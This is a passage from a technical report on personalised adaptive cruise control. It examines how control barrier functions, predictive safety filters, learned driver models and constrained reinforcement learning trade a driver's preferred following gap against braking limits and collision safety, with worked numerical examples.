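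If the driver has set 34 m/s and the barrier holds the car at 30 m/s, the error stays at 4 m/s and the speed condition is still satisfied with δ = 16c. Because δ appears only in that condition, the controller cannot go below the minimum gap to get closer to the set speed, however large the weight p.

While the gap is above the minimum, γ determines how the car approaches a slower leader. Suppose a car would otherwise hold 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s, with T = 1.0 s. With γ = 1, the barrier starts to slow the car at a gap of 40 m and braking peaks at 3.7 m/s², while with γ = 0.2 it starts at 80 m and braking peaks at 1.3 m/s². Both settings protect the same minimum gap, so a designer could let drivers choose between them. This choice might be more useful than another gap setting for drivers who switch the system off while closing in on the leader.

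The simpler condition also works after a cut-in, when h is already negative. The logarithm in the 2014 version is undefined there, but −γ·h becomes positive and forces the gap to grow. If a car merges 20 m ahead at the same 30 m/s, h is −10 m, and with γ = 0.3 the acceleration limit is −3 m/s². The shortfall then shrinks to 1 m in just under eight seconds. The same pull back towards the safe set gives the condition some tolerance of modelling errors. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies this tolerance.

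### What happens to a driver's preferred gap

In Ames and colleagues' original design, the driver chooses the speed but not the gap. Behind a slower vehicle, the car accelerates towards the chosen speed until the barrier prevents it, so the gap shrinks towards the minimum. A driver who prefers a 2.5-second gap would end up with a gap of 1.8 seconds.

Personalisation therefore needs a different controller, one that aims for the driver's preferred gap, with the barrier filtering its commands for safety. *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks* (2022) describes such a combination for a controller that saves energy. The barrier keeps the truck at least as safe as a chosen safety controller would, whatever the energy-saving controller commands. A controller fitted to one driver's habits could replace the energy-saving one.

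The gap such a car settles at follows directly from the acceleration limit. In steady following, both vehicles travel at the same speed and the car's acceleration is zero. The filter applies the smaller of two accelerations: the one the personal controller proposes and the one the barrier permits. The first is zero at the preferred gap and positive at longer gaps. The second is zero at the minimum gap and also positive at longer ones. The smaller of the two is therefore zero at whichever gap is longer:

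steady gap = the larger of the preferred gap and the minimum gap

With a minimum gap of 1.0 second, a driver who prefers 1.5 seconds gets the 45 m they want at 30 m/s. A driver who prefers 0.8 seconds would like 24 m but gets 30 m, as does anyone else who prefers less than 1.0 second. The original design's minimum of 1.8 seconds would override many more drivers, including the average driver in the Washington road study, who kept a gap of about 1.4 seconds on faster roads.

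Even a driver who prefers a 1.5-second gap may notice the filter when traffic slows. If that driver is travelling at 30 m/s, 45 m behind a leader that has slowed to 20 m/s, the filter limits acceleration to +5 m/s² with γ = 1, which is no restriction in practice, and to −7 m/s² with γ = 0.2. A low γ makes braking gentler when the car approaches a slower leader from far away, but it also makes the filter intervene more often for drivers whose preferred gap is well above the minimum.

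A car following at the minimum gap has no spare distance when the car ahead brakes. If the car ahead brakes at 7 m/s², the follower must brake almost at once, and the braking it needs rises towards 7 m/s² over the next few seconds. After 0.56 seconds it needs more than 3 m/s², the most that the BMW's cruise control in Munich could apply. Matching a preference for short gaps therefore uses up any margin above the minimum, and the safety guarantee then depends on how hard the car can brake.

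### When the brakes are too weak

A car that may brake at no more than 3 m/s² cannot obey an acceleration limit of −10 m/s². The optimisation problem then has no solution, and engineers call it infeasible. In the example, if the leader stayed at 20 m/s, braking at 3 m/s² would slow the car to the leader's speed 13 m behind it, a time gap of 0.67 seconds. The cars would not collide, but the gap would be below the 1.0-second minimum.

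Ames and colleagues' remedy in 2014 was to reserve the distance that the car will lose while slowing down. If b is the strongest braking available, the modified barrier is

h = D − T·v − (v − v_lead)²/(2b)

whenever the car is faster than its leader. For the same two speeds and b = 3 m/s², the car now needs 47 m instead of 30, so it starts braking while its brakes are still strong enough.

In a simulated test, the leader travelled at a constant 50 km/h. The car started 100 m behind at 72 km/h, with its cruise control set to 86 km/h. With the plain barrier, the car kept the minimum gap but exceeded the intended limit of 0.3 g (about 3 m/s²) when accelerating and braking. With the modified barrier, it stayed within the limit, began braking earlier and stayed further back.

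The 2014 barrier assumes the leader holds its speed. In 2016, Ames and colleagues let the leader brake to a standstill and calculated the distance the car needs if it responds with its own maximum braking. They give an "optimal" barrier, which requires the smallest gap that maintains the minimum time gap throughout the stop, and a simpler "conservative" one. The table applies their formulas to two cars travelling at 30 m/s, with T = 1.0 s and a leader that may brake at up to 7 m/s².

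| Car's own braking limit | Optimal barrier | Conservative barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² | 30 m (1.0 s) | 30 m (1.0 s) |
| 5 m/s² | 30 m (1.0 s) | 56 m (1.9 s) |
| 4 m/s² | 50 m (1.7 s) | 78 m (2.6 s) |
| 3 m/s² | 87 m (2.9 s) | 116 m (3.9 s) |

These are the gaps the car must keep in ordinary steady traffic, in case the leader brakes. With a braking limit of 3 m/s², even the optimal barrier would keep a driver who prefers a 1.5-second gap 2.9 seconds behind the leader on the motorway. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), the same limit requires only 23 m, or 1.5 seconds, so this driver would get the preferred gap in town. To allow short preferred gaps at higher speeds, a designer has to let the filter brake much harder than the personal controller does. The method permits this because the two can use different braking limits.

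Both barriers assume that the car responds without delay, and the optimal one leaves little room for error. If the car can brake at 5 m/s², the optimal barrier allows a gap of 30 m, but a car that takes one second to respond would need 56 m just to avoid a collision. The conservative barrier requires 56 m, so it would still prevent a collision with that delay. It keeps the time gap for the initial speed in reserve until the car stops, which gives the ordinary braking-distance formula with T in place of the response time.

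Researchers have also tried to avoid infeasibility by adjusting how quickly the car may approach the minimum gap. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2024) adds penalties to the functions that play the role of γ, with cruise control as the example. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2023) lets such terms vary over time to handle changing road conditions. Braking earlier helps when the car approaches a slower leader from a distance. But once the car is following at the minimum gap, h is zero and γ has no effect, so if the leader brakes hard, the car can still need more braking than its brakes can deliver.

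The remaining option is to relax the barrier condition. Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed (2025), in *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, add a penalised slack to the condition, so the optimisation can still return a command when the brakes are too weak to satisfy it. Their controller counts the steps with too little margin and switches to a more cautious filter when too many occur within a short period. In simulated encounters with pedestrians whose position was uncertain by 5 m, 94 to 96% of 300 runs ended without a collision. The slack formally turns the barrier back into a soft penalty, so a personalised car should use it only when the brakes have reached their limit, and never because the driver would like to be closer.

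### Tests on scale cars and trucks

According to Ames and colleagues' 2016 paper, controllers of this type have run on scale-model cars with an embedded processor. The optimisation is small enough for such hardware. Related controllers ran 200 to 1,000 times a second on scale cars and walking robots.

Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) reported the first test on a full-size road vehicle in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. They put a barrier filter on a heavy truck, driven without a trailer, and had it respond to a vehicle ahead that braked harshly. The filter had kept the safe distance in simulation but failed to do so on the real truck, because in the model the truck carried out braking commands exactly, while the real braking system responded in a more complicated way.

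We can estimate the effect of such an error from the acceleration limit. If the brakes always deliver e m/s² less deceleration than the filter commands, h can fall to −T·e/γ. With T = 1.0 s, a shortfall of 1 m/s² can leave the gap 1 m below the minimum when γ is 1 and 5 m below it when γ is 0.2, so weak brakes reduce the gap more at the gentle setting.

Alan and colleagues calculate how much disturbances will enlarge the set of states the vehicle can reach, and strengthen the barrier condition to keep that enlargement small. After they measured the truck's actuation errors and redesigned the filter to account for them, the truck braked early and hard enough to keep its distance. Worn brakes or a heavy load could produce larger errors than those measured on that truck, and a carmaker would have to allow for them before promising any driver a gap close to the minimum.

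The other truck experiment, with the energy-saving controller, used two safety controllers in turn. One used a range sensor to respond to the nearest vehicle, and the other responded to a connected vehicle ahead. Neither truck test included a driver's preferred gap, so the result for steady following relies on the mathematics.

### Braking less, and allowing for uncertain leaders

A filter that allows for every possible error intervenes when it doesn't need to. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) simulates cruise control in a car whose air and rolling resistance is unknown. A barrier designed for the worst case applied the brakes far earlier than necessary. An adaptive version estimated the resistance while driving and used it to help slow the car, so it braked less. It also closed the gap to the car ahead more aggressively,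 without leaving the safe set. The ride was smoother partly because the adaptive version gave up extra distance that the worst-case barrier had kept.

Worst-case designs do not always brake early, though. *Robust Adaptive Discrete-Time Control Barrier Certificate* (2025) compares several controllers in another cruise control simulation, where the non-adaptive robust barrier reacted more slowly to the critical situation and had to brake harder from about seven seconds onwards. Whether adaptation makes a car brake earlier or later seems to depend on the scenario, so neither simulation can show what drivers would feel in ordinary traffic. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (Gacsi, Cohen and Molnar, 2025) presents a method for steering around obstacles that enlarges the safe set while avoiding rapid jumps in the command.

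*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) addresses what happens once the gap has already fallen below the minimum, for instance because another car has cut in. It defines an outer boundary that the system should respect and an inner one that it must never cross. The correction stiffens like a spring as the system moves from the outer boundary towards the inner one. In a car, the outer boundary could be the minimum gap and the inner one a few metres of clear road. The paper demonstrates the method on a simulated object approaching a wall, and the basic examples place no limit on the object's acceleration. A real car would again need brakes strong enough to stop it from crossing the inner boundary.

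The leader's braking is harder to estimate than the car's own drag. In *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, Lee, Han and Chung (2026) use data instead of assuming the worst case. They collect samples of how lead vehicles accelerate and brake, sort them, and choose a braking value that only a small share of leaders should exceed. They then use a technique called conformal prediction to calculate how far to raise that value to allow for the limited number of samples. The result is again a simple upper limit on the car's acceleration, which a filter can enforce. If the samples are representative, the limit guarantees safety over a fixed number of steps with a chosen probability.

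Of 10,000 simulated trials, 99.97% met the safety criterion, well above the required 85%. A trial passed if a large enough share of its short time windows stayed safe, so the gap could still fall below the minimum during a passing trial. The filter permitted an average of 5.90 m/s² more acceleration than a worst-case barrier. That is a large difference for a cruise control, but a driver would notice it only when the worst-case barrier would have restricted the car's acceleration.

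To guarantee a failure probability below 5% over ten steps with 85% confidence, the formulas require about 80,000 samples. They also assume that the leader's acceleration at each step is independent of the step before. Real braking lasts for seconds, so a leader that is braking hard now will very probably still be braking hard a tenth of a second later. Several steps of hard braking in a row are therefore much more likely than the formulas assume, and they occur in the emergencies for which a car needs its minimum gap.

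## A learned driver model behind a predictive safety filter

In *Gaussian Process-Based Personalized Adaptive Cruise Control*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) at Vanderbilt University and Toyota combined a learned preference with a safety filter, which neither truck experiment did. They trained a driver model on one person's driving. The model proposes an acceleration, and the filter changes it as little as possible to prevent a rear-end collision. In a simulator, drivers overrode this system much less often than they overrode two standard controllers. But the filter assumes that the lead vehicle will keep its present speed, so it allows any gap when both cars are travelling at the same speed.

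### Learning one driver's acceleration

The driver model takes the gap, the car's own speed and the lead vehicle's speed, and predicts the acceleration that this driver would choose. Wang and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar recorded examples and doesn't need a fixed formula for the driver's behaviour. Suppose the car is 40 m behind the lead vehicle and both are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The method compares this situation with every moment in the driver's recording and combines their accelerations, giving most weight to the closest matches. The weights also allow for duplication, so ten nearly identical moments don't count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

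The similarity of two moments is proportional to

exp(−(x² + y² + z²)/2)

where x, y and z are the differences in gap, own speed and lead speed, each divided by a length scale that training fits to the driver. For one driver in the experiment, the length scale for the gap was 14.4 m, and for another it was 4.3 m. If two moments have the same speeds but gaps that differ by 10 m, their similarity is 0.79 of the maximum for the first driver and 0.07 for the second. What the first driver did at 50 m is therefore a good guide to what they would do at 40 m, while the second driver's model needs examples from much closer to 40 m.

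A model can predict each recorded acceleration well and still follow the car ahead badly. In ordinary training, every prediction starts from the recorded gap and speed, so errors don't build up. When the model controls the car, each acceleration changes the speed and gap from which the next prediction starts. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² changes the speed by 1 m/s and the gap by 10 m after 20 seconds.

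Wang and colleagues therefore trained the model on simulated trajectories. Each simulation starts from the recorded initial gap and speed and replays the lead vehicle's recorded speed, but the model's accelerations move the following car. The training program compares these accelerations with the driver's, adjusts the model and reruns the simulation until the match stops improving. In their experiments, models trained this way followed stably, while models trained in the ordinary way usually did not. Wang and colleagues offer no proof of stability.

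About 60 seconds of driving, or 600 readings at ten per second, were enough for a reasonable model. Training fits only five numbers: the three length scales, the typical size of the driver's accelerations and the amount of noise. The rest of the model comes directly from the recorded readings. Short recordings also keep the computation manageable, because it grows with the cube of the number of readings.

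A minute of driving data is enough only for the kind of driving it contains. The model's default prediction is zero acceleration, so its predictions move towards zero in situations unlike any in the recording. In the training drives, the leader travelled at 25 to 35 m/s. If a leader brakes to 10 m/s, the model has hardly any relevant examples and may propose holding the present speed when the car needs to brake. The Gaussian process also calculates how uncertain each prediction is, but Wang and colleagues use that figure only to interpret the model, so high uncertainty doesn't make the car drive more cautiously.

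To check the model's accuracy, the researchers trained it on 100 seconds of driving and simulated the next 100. For one person's drive, the typical (root-mean-square) error in the gap was 5 m, or 0.17 seconds at 30 m/s. A simple linear formula fitted to the same drive had a gap error of 6.4 m but was slightly more accurate on speed and acceleration. For that driver, the Gaussian process was only a little better than an ordinary cruise control law with personal settings.

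### What the filter allows

A predictive safety filter simulates the next few moments before it passes on a command. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021) designed one that keeps a racing car within the track boundaries, whatever controller is driving it. The filter applies the controller's command if it can certify that the command is safe, and otherwise substitutes another.

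Unlike the barrier filters in the previous section, which compute a limit from the present state alone, the version for cruise control predicts the gap and both speeds over several steps of a tenth of a second. It looks for the accelerations that keep every predicted state in the safe set with the smallest total squared change from the driver model's proposals. If the proposals already meet the safety condition, the filter leaves them unchanged. The published optimisation problem mistakenly predicts the states from the model's original accelerations, so changing the command would have no effect on them.

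Let s be the gap, Δv the lead vehicle's speed minus the car's own, and a_min the hardest braking allowed, which Wang and colleagues set to −3 m/s². A state is safe if the car is no faster than its leader (Δv ≥ 0), or if

s + Δv²/(2·a_min) > 0

Because a_min is negative, the second term is how much the gap will shrink while the car slows to the leader's speed. A car travelling at 30 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s gets 16.7 m closer in the 3.3 seconds it needs to match that speed, so the filter requires a gap of more than 16.7 m.

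Ames and colleagues' 2014 modified barrier required 47 m in the same situation because it also leaves room for the minimum time gap of 1.0 second. Wang and colleagues' filter leaves no such room and would let the car finish slowing down with the bumpers almost touching. The 4 m length in the filter's settings is the length of the car, not a minimum distance, and it cancels out of the formula.

*Systems and Methods for Personalizing Adaptive Cruise Control in a Vehicle* (2023), a patent application for the same kind of system, describes the filter's output as "certified" commands. The application's examples of safety requirements include not hitting the lead vehicle and not following it too closely, while the safe set in Wang and colleagues' paper rules out only collisions.

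### Four drivers in a simulator

The experiment used a driving simulator built from a gaming laptop, a steering wheel with pedals and a game engine. Two women and two men each drove manually behind a lead vehicle for 200 seconds on a three-lane motorway to provide data for their personal models. The lead vehicle reproduced the speeds of a real recorded trip. Each driver then took three 200-second trips, one with their own model and the filter and one with each of two standard controllers, without knowing which was in use. They could interrupt the cruise control by pressing a pedal whenever they felt uncomfortable, and it resumed as soon as they let go.

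| Driver | Own model | Constant-time-gap controller | Intelligent driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6% | 4.9% | 12.5% |
| B | 5.6% | 16.6% | 29.7% |
| C | 11.3% | 23.5% | 67.1% |
| D | 2.1% | 4.7% | 23.6% |
| Average | 4.9% | 12.4% | 33.2% |

The percentages are the share of the trip that the driver spent overriding the system. On average, the personal model reduced this share by 60% compared with the constant-time-gap controller and by 85% compared with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for simulating traffic. The paper's text gives slightly different results, with an average of 4.33% for the personal model and no overrides by driver B.

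All four drivers overrode their own model least. If drivers were equally content with the constant-time-gap controller, all four would still favour their own model by chance one time in sixteen. The results are promising, but four drivers are too few to confirm this preference.

The 85% reduction probably has little to do with personalisation. The intelligent driver model was set to a top speed of 30 m/s, although the lead vehicle drove at up to 35 m/s. Behind a leader travelling at a steady 28 m/s, this controller would settle about 90 m back, and above 30 m/s it could not keep up. The constant-time-gap controller is a fairer comparison, but its steady gap at 30 m/s was 58 m (1.9 seconds), and it corrected errors slowly, adding only 0.26 m/s² of acceleration when the gap was 20 m too long. A more responsive standard controller with a shorter gap setting might have suited these drivers just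 as well.

Driver B said he overrode the system when he felt he was "falling behind from the lead vehicle" and expected cars from the next lane to cut in. He pressed the accelerator with both standard controllers. Matching his driving more closely therefore meant a shorter gap, which leaves less room for braking.

Wang and colleagues did not report each controller's smallest gap, so their results cannot show how much safety margin the drivers gave up for fewer overrides. They also did not test hard braking by the lead vehicle or count how often the filter changed a command. The filter almost certainly never changed one, because at a gap of 20 m it does nothing until the car is closing at about 11 m/s, and to close that fast on this lead vehicle, the car would have had to travel at 36 m/s or more. The trips therefore tested the driver model but not the filter. Override time is also an imperfect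 measure of satisfaction.

### When the leader brakes

When both cars travel at the same speed, Δv is zero and the filter allows any gap greater than zero. In steady following, the filter therefore never intervenes, and the car keeps whatever gap its driver model has learned. If a driver follows 9 m behind the car ahead at 30 m/s, a time gap of 0.3 seconds, the cruise control will do the same.

Suppose the leader then brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower immediately brakes at the filter's limit of 3 m/s². After t seconds, the gap has shrunk by 1.5·t² metres, so the cars collide after 2.4 seconds at a closing speed of 7.3 m/s (26 km/h).

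An immediate response is the best case. If the driver model keeps proposing a constant speed, the filter has to start the braking itself. It brakes too late because it predicts at every step that the leader is about to stop slowing down. The table shows what happens from a gap of 9 m if the filter starts braking only when the car reaches the edge of the safe set. A filter that plans several steps ahead would start somewhat earlier.

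| Leader's braking | Follower brakes at 3 m/s² at once | Follower brakes at 3 m/s² at the edge of the safe set |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | No collision, gap stays at 9 m | Collision after 2.6 s at 5.2 m/s |
| 6 m/s² | Collision after 2.4 s at 7.3 m/s | Collision after 1.8 s at 8.5 m/s |

The follower can therefore hit the leader even if the leader brakes no harder than the follower can. Once the follower has left the safe set, no permitted braking can bring its next predicted state back inside, so the optimisation has no solution. Wang and colleagues guarantee safety only while a solution exists. They also assume that the follower carries out commands without delay, the kind of assumption that made the barrier filter fail on the real truck.

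A driver who prefers a more ordinary gap isn't safe either if the cruise control has to brake without help. Suppose the gap is 45 m (1.5 seconds) and both cars start braking at the same moment, the leader at 6 m/s² and the follower at 3 m/s². They collide after 5.5 seconds at a closing speed of 13.4 m/s, which is higher than from a 9 m gap because the difference in speed has longer to grow. However, the longer gap gives the driver or an emergency brake three more seconds to respond.

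### Planning for the worst case

In his Berkeley dissertation, *Predictive Control under Uncertainty for Safe Autonomous Driving*, Carvalho (2016) had already warned that controllers that assume the lead vehicle will keep a constant speed or acceleration work well in practice but are likely to run into a leader that brakes suddenly to a stop. He and two colleagues had developed an alternative, first in *Autonomous car following* (2015). A model trained on real driving supplies an acceleration, as in the later Toyota system, but a predictive controller then tracks it subject to constraints. In *A Learning-Based Framework for Velocity Control in Autonomous Driving*, Lefèvre, Carvalho and Borrelli (2016) also estimate the driver model's confidence in each prediction and use this in the controller's objective. Their controller can therefore take account of situations that the training data hardly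 cover, whereas the Gaussian-process system handles these no differently from familiar ones.

The dissertation explains the safety constraint in detail. At every planned step, the car must stay at least a set distance (5 m in the experiments) behind the place where the leader would be if it had been braking as hard as possible since the start of the plan. A plan covers only a short period, so its final state must also leave the car able to stop in time. In simplified form, this last condition is

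s ≥ 5 m + v²/(2b) − v_lead²/(2b_lead)

where b is the car's own maximum braking and b_lead the leader's. This is the braking formula from the start of the report with no response time and an extra 5 m. The full version also covers a follower that stops before its leader, and the time that brakes take to reach full force.

In *Multimodel Approach to Personalized Autonomous Adaptive Cruise Control*, Bolduc, Guo and Jia (2019) take an approach between these two. They also assume a steady leader, but require a time gap of at least 1 second, a distance of at least 10 m and a time to collision of at least 4 seconds. The next table compares the gaps that the three systems require at 30 m/s if the car can brake at 3 m/s² and the leader at 6 m/s².

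| Leader's speed | Wang and colleagues | Bolduc and colleagues | Carvalho, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | Anything above 0 m | 30 m | 80 m |
| 25 m/s | 4 m | 30 m | 103 m |
| 20 m/s | 17 m | 40 m | 122 m |

In the braking example, the car needs 75 m to avoid a collision, so among these rules only Carvalho's would prevent one. But his rule depends heavily on the braking values. If both cars can brake at 6 m/s², it requires only 5 m at equal speeds, because it assumes the follower responds at once. A one-second delay would add 30 m.

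The optimisation applies the constraint on planned distances as a soft penalty, with a weight meant to be large enough that the penalty works like a hard constraint whenever the car can still satisfy it. When the car cannot, as after a close cut-in, the penalty lets the controller come as near as possible to satisfying the constraint.

Carvalho tested this at low speed with virtual lead vehicles. In one run, the car, a Hyundai Grandeur, was travelling at about 6.5 m/s when a virtual vehicle appeared 8 m ahead at 5 m/s. The driver model's braking was too gentle to preserve the 5 m minimum gap, so the controller braked harder and the gap stayed above 5 m. Wang and colleagues' filter would not have intervened at that point, since it requires only 0.4 m at those speeds. In another run, the virtual vehicle appeared 4 m ahead, already inside the minimum gap, and the controller applied its maximum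 braking. The tests show the constraint taking effect on a real car, but they did not include a lead vehicle braking hard at motorway speed.

### The cost in fidelity

A strict constraint makes different drivers' cars behave more alike. With the braking values in the table, anyone who prefers a gap of less than 80 m at 30 m/s (2.7 seconds) gets 80 m, including the average driver in the Washington road study. Each driver's personal model would still affect how the car speeds up and approaches other vehicles, as long as the gap didn't fall below the minimum.

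As with the barrier filters, allowing stronger emergency braking would give drivers back most of their choice of gap. If the car may brake at 5 m/s² and the leader still brakes at 6 m/s², Carvalho's simplified rule requires a gap of 20 m at 30 m/s, or 50 m with a one-second delay. Even with the delay, a driver who prefers a gap of 1.7 seconds or more could then have it.

Bolduc and colleagues tested a much milder limit, a minimum time gap of one second. They recorded five people in a simulator, whose preferred time gaps ranged from 0.79 to 3.2 seconds. When they simulated one person's driver model together with the constraints, the one-second minimum lengthened the following distance for most of the drive. When the leader stopped at the end, the driver model became unstable and would have made the car accelerate and brake violently, but with the constraints the car simply stopped.

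Bolduc and colleagues set the minimum gap at one second, although they note that US driver training recommends two. People tend to follow more closely in a simulator, where they overestimate distances and face no danger, so the researchers chose a shorter limit to reflect what these drivers intended. They call the choice arbitrary. Relaxing a hard constraint to suit the drivers it is meant to restrain reduces the protection it gives.

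The Berkeley results don't show how much the worst-case constraint reduces fidelity to the driver's style. For each of five drivers, the researchers compared a personal model with one trained on the other four. The personal models came closer to the driver's own behaviour, by 27% for a measure of engine load and by 49.5% for inverse time to collision. But these simulations assessed the driver models, and neither measure captures the steady gap. In a road test, the driver pressed a button to switch the Grandeur from a cautious person's model to a more aggressive one, and the car closed to a much shorter time gap. The constraint evidently allowed some differences in style.

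Carvalho considers the worst case only for vehicles that are in the car's lane or seem about to enter it, because preparing for every possible lane change would make the car slow down often and unnecessarily. In one of his simulations, a car with a target speed of 15 m/s never passed a vehicle doing 10 m/s in the next lane, because that vehicle could have swerved in front of it at any moment.

His system instead estimates whether a neighbour is changing lanes. In 28 cut-ins recorded on real roads, it recognised the merging vehicle 1.28 seconds earlier on average than the test car's existing system. In simulations of those cut-ins, the earlier recognition reduced average peak braking from 3.0 to 2.0 m/s². This would help a driver like B, who dislikes long gaps partly because other cars move into them, though it wouldn't prevent the cut-ins.

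Wang and colleagues could adopt the stricter assumption without retraining the driver models, by replacing the inequality that defines their safe set. But with braking limited to 3 m/s², the car would then follow at 80 m. Their drivers already overrode the constant-time-gap controller, which settled at 58 m, for 12.4% of the trip. At 80 m they would probably press the accelerator more often, and they would set the gap themselves whenever they did.

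## Reinforcement learning with a one-second minimum gap

A controller can also learn to keep a minimum gap while it learns a driving style, instead of relying on a separate safety filter. In *Adaptive Autopilot*, Selvaraj, Vitale and colleagues (2024) trained one controller for each of three styles, all with a minimum time gap of one second. The normal and conservative controllers reproduced their styles almost exactly. The aggressive one was much less accurate, because aggressive drivers tend to follow at less than a second.

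The method is reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent drives many simulated trips and gradually adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent earns reward for accelerating as a human would. A second score, called the cost, records when the gap is too short.

### Sorting drivers by a few seconds of driving

The driving data come from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. Each of the six sites covers 420 m, which a car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) crosses in 14 seconds. That is too short to learn one person's habits, since Wang and colleagues needed about a minute for their driver model. Selvaraj and colleagues therefore pooled thousands of drivers. They kept vehicles that followed the same leader for at least ten seconds without changing lanes, and got about 2.6 million readings, taken 80 milliseconds apart.

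Selvaraj and colleagues use rules to label each reading by the time gap the driver seems to be aiming for. One second or less is aggressive, about 1.5 seconds is normal, and 1.8 seconds or more is conservative. For example, when a car is less than a second behind a leader that is pulling away at a steady speed, they label acceleration of more than 0.15 m/s² aggressive, deceleration of more than 0.15 m/s² conservative, and anything in between normal. They then classify the driver's style by the mix of labels over the whole drive.

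One driver can supply readings to all three groups. The aggressive group consists largely of moments when drivers were closing the gap, and the car was speeding up in 73% of its readings. In the conservative group, the car was slowing down in 85% of readings. The system is closer to a choice of three settings than to a copy of its driver. An owner who selected the aggressive controller would get the average behaviour of that group, whether their own usual gap was 0.6 or 0.95 seconds.

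For each group, the researchers trained a neural network to predict the driver's acceleration from the time gap, the car's speed, and the leader's recent speeds and accelerations. Its predictions were off by about 0.14 m/s² on average. The intelligent driver model, a traffic formula that Wang and colleagues also used for comparison, was off by 0.39 to 0.62 m/s² even after refitting to the same data. Both errors would be larger in a car, because the rules had grouped the test readings partly by the acceleration being predicted, which narrowed the range of possible answers.

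### A penalty that adjusts its own weight

In training, the agent takes the place of the human follower behind a recorded leader. Every 80 milliseconds it picks an acceleration between −4 and +4 m/s². If this differs from the network's prediction by e, the agent's reward for that step is

1 − 2·tanh(2e)

This is 1 for a perfect match, zero for an error of about 0.27 m/s², and close to −1 for large errors. Abrupt changes in acceleration lose up to one more point. Separately, each step with a time gap under one second has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of zero. (The published formula has the inequality reversed and would charge for long gaps, but the text and results fit the intended version.)

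The aim is to find the agent with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a threshold. Selvaraj and colleagues use an algorithm from Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, who developed it at the games company Ubisoft for controlling video-game characters. It combines the two scores using a weight λ between 0 and 1, called the Lagrange multiplier:

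(1 − λ)·reward − λ·(cost − threshold)

The agent learns to maximise this total while the training program adjusts λ. The program raises λ when the cost is above the threshold, so that short gaps count for more and imitation for less. It lowers λ, to zero if necessary, when the cost is below the threshold.

The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the right penalty weight, which can be very hard. Roy and colleagues used fixed penalties to train a character to reach a goal while avoiding lava and keeping a marker in view. Only two of 49 combinations of weights worked well. When they added a requirement not to run out of energy, none of 343 combinations did.

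As a simplified example, suppose an aggressive style receives a reward of 1 per step at a gap of 0.9 seconds, but only 0.6 at 1.0 second. Leaving out the threshold, which is the same for both gaps, following at 0.9 seconds scores (1 − λ) − λ, and following at 1.0 second scores 0.6·(1 − λ). The shorter gap scores higher as long as λ is below 0.29. If λ starts at zero, the agent follows too closely, the cost exceeds the threshold, and λ rises past 0.29. The agent then drops back, the cost disappears, and λ falls again. Over time, λ stays near 0.29, and the agent spends as much time at 0.9 seconds as the threshold allows. A style that has its highest reward at 1.5 seconds never incurs the cost, so its λ falls to zero.

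### What the minimum gap cost each style

The trained agents followed this pattern. Only the aggressive agent still needed a nonzero λ at the end of training. The table gives the errors in m/s². The network's error is a mean absolute error against real drivers, and the agent's is a root-mean-square error against the network's predictions.

| Style | Intended time gap | Network's error | Agent's error |
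|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.0 s or less | 0.136 | 0.282 |
| Normal | About 1.5 s | 0.141 | 0.043 |
| Conservative | 1.8 s or more | 0.142 | 0.013 |

The aggressive agent's error was more than six times the normal agent's and over twenty times the conservative agent's. If constant, the aggressive agent's error of 0.282 m/s² would earn a similarity reward of about zero, compared with 0.83 for the normal agent's error and 0.95 for the conservative agent's. The minimum gap did not constrain the normal and conservative agents, so only the aggressive agent tested it.

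Some of the aggressive agent's error may have causes other than the minimum gap. Selvaraj and colleagues also trained an aggressive agent without the constraint, and its time gap became unsafe. But they don't report that agent's imitation error, which would show how closely an agent can match the aggressive style without a minimum gap. They also don't report how often, or how far, the gap fell below one second with and without the constraint. Their results therefore give an estimate of how much the minimum gap reduces fidelity, but not of how much it improves safety.

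A longer minimum would also have affected the other styles. The first braking example gave a minimum of 1.9 seconds at 30 m/s. That is longer than the normal group's gaps and close to the conservative group's, which are most often just under two seconds.

### A limit on the average

Selvaraj and colleagues write that the aggressive agent kept its gap around one second without violating the threshold, but in the next sentence they describe it braking smoothly "when the headway drops below the safety threshold". Such drops would be unsurprising with this method, because the constraint limits the expected cost over many drives and permits some steps below one second.

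The number of steps at which the gap may be too short depends on how one reads the threshold of 0.1. Roy and colleagues' algorithm averages the cost over steps, so 0.1 means that the gap may be too short 10% of the time, or for 1.4 seconds of a 14-second drive. Selvaraj and colleagues' own formula, taken literally, is far stricter. It limits a discounted sum, in which each step counts 1% less than the one before, so 0.1 would allow one 80-millisecond lapse at the start of every tenth drive. They don't say which version they ran. Under either version, an agent that earns more reward by following closely has an incentive to use up the whole allowance.

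The cost is also the same however far the gap falls below one second. At 30 m/s, a step at 29 m has the same cost as a step at 9 m. And because the limit applies to the average, an agent could meet it while driving badly behind the few leaders that brake hard, as long as it drove perfectly behind the rest. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a variant that addresses the second problem by learning a separate multiplier for each state.

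A further limitation is that the agent cannot brake hard immediately. Its acceleration can change by only 0.24 m/s² per step, so it takes about 1.3 seconds to reach full braking of 4 m/s² from a steady speed, and 2.7 seconds from full acceleration. At 30 m/s, building up to full braking from a steady speed adds almost 20 m to the stopping distance, as much as responding two thirds of a second later.

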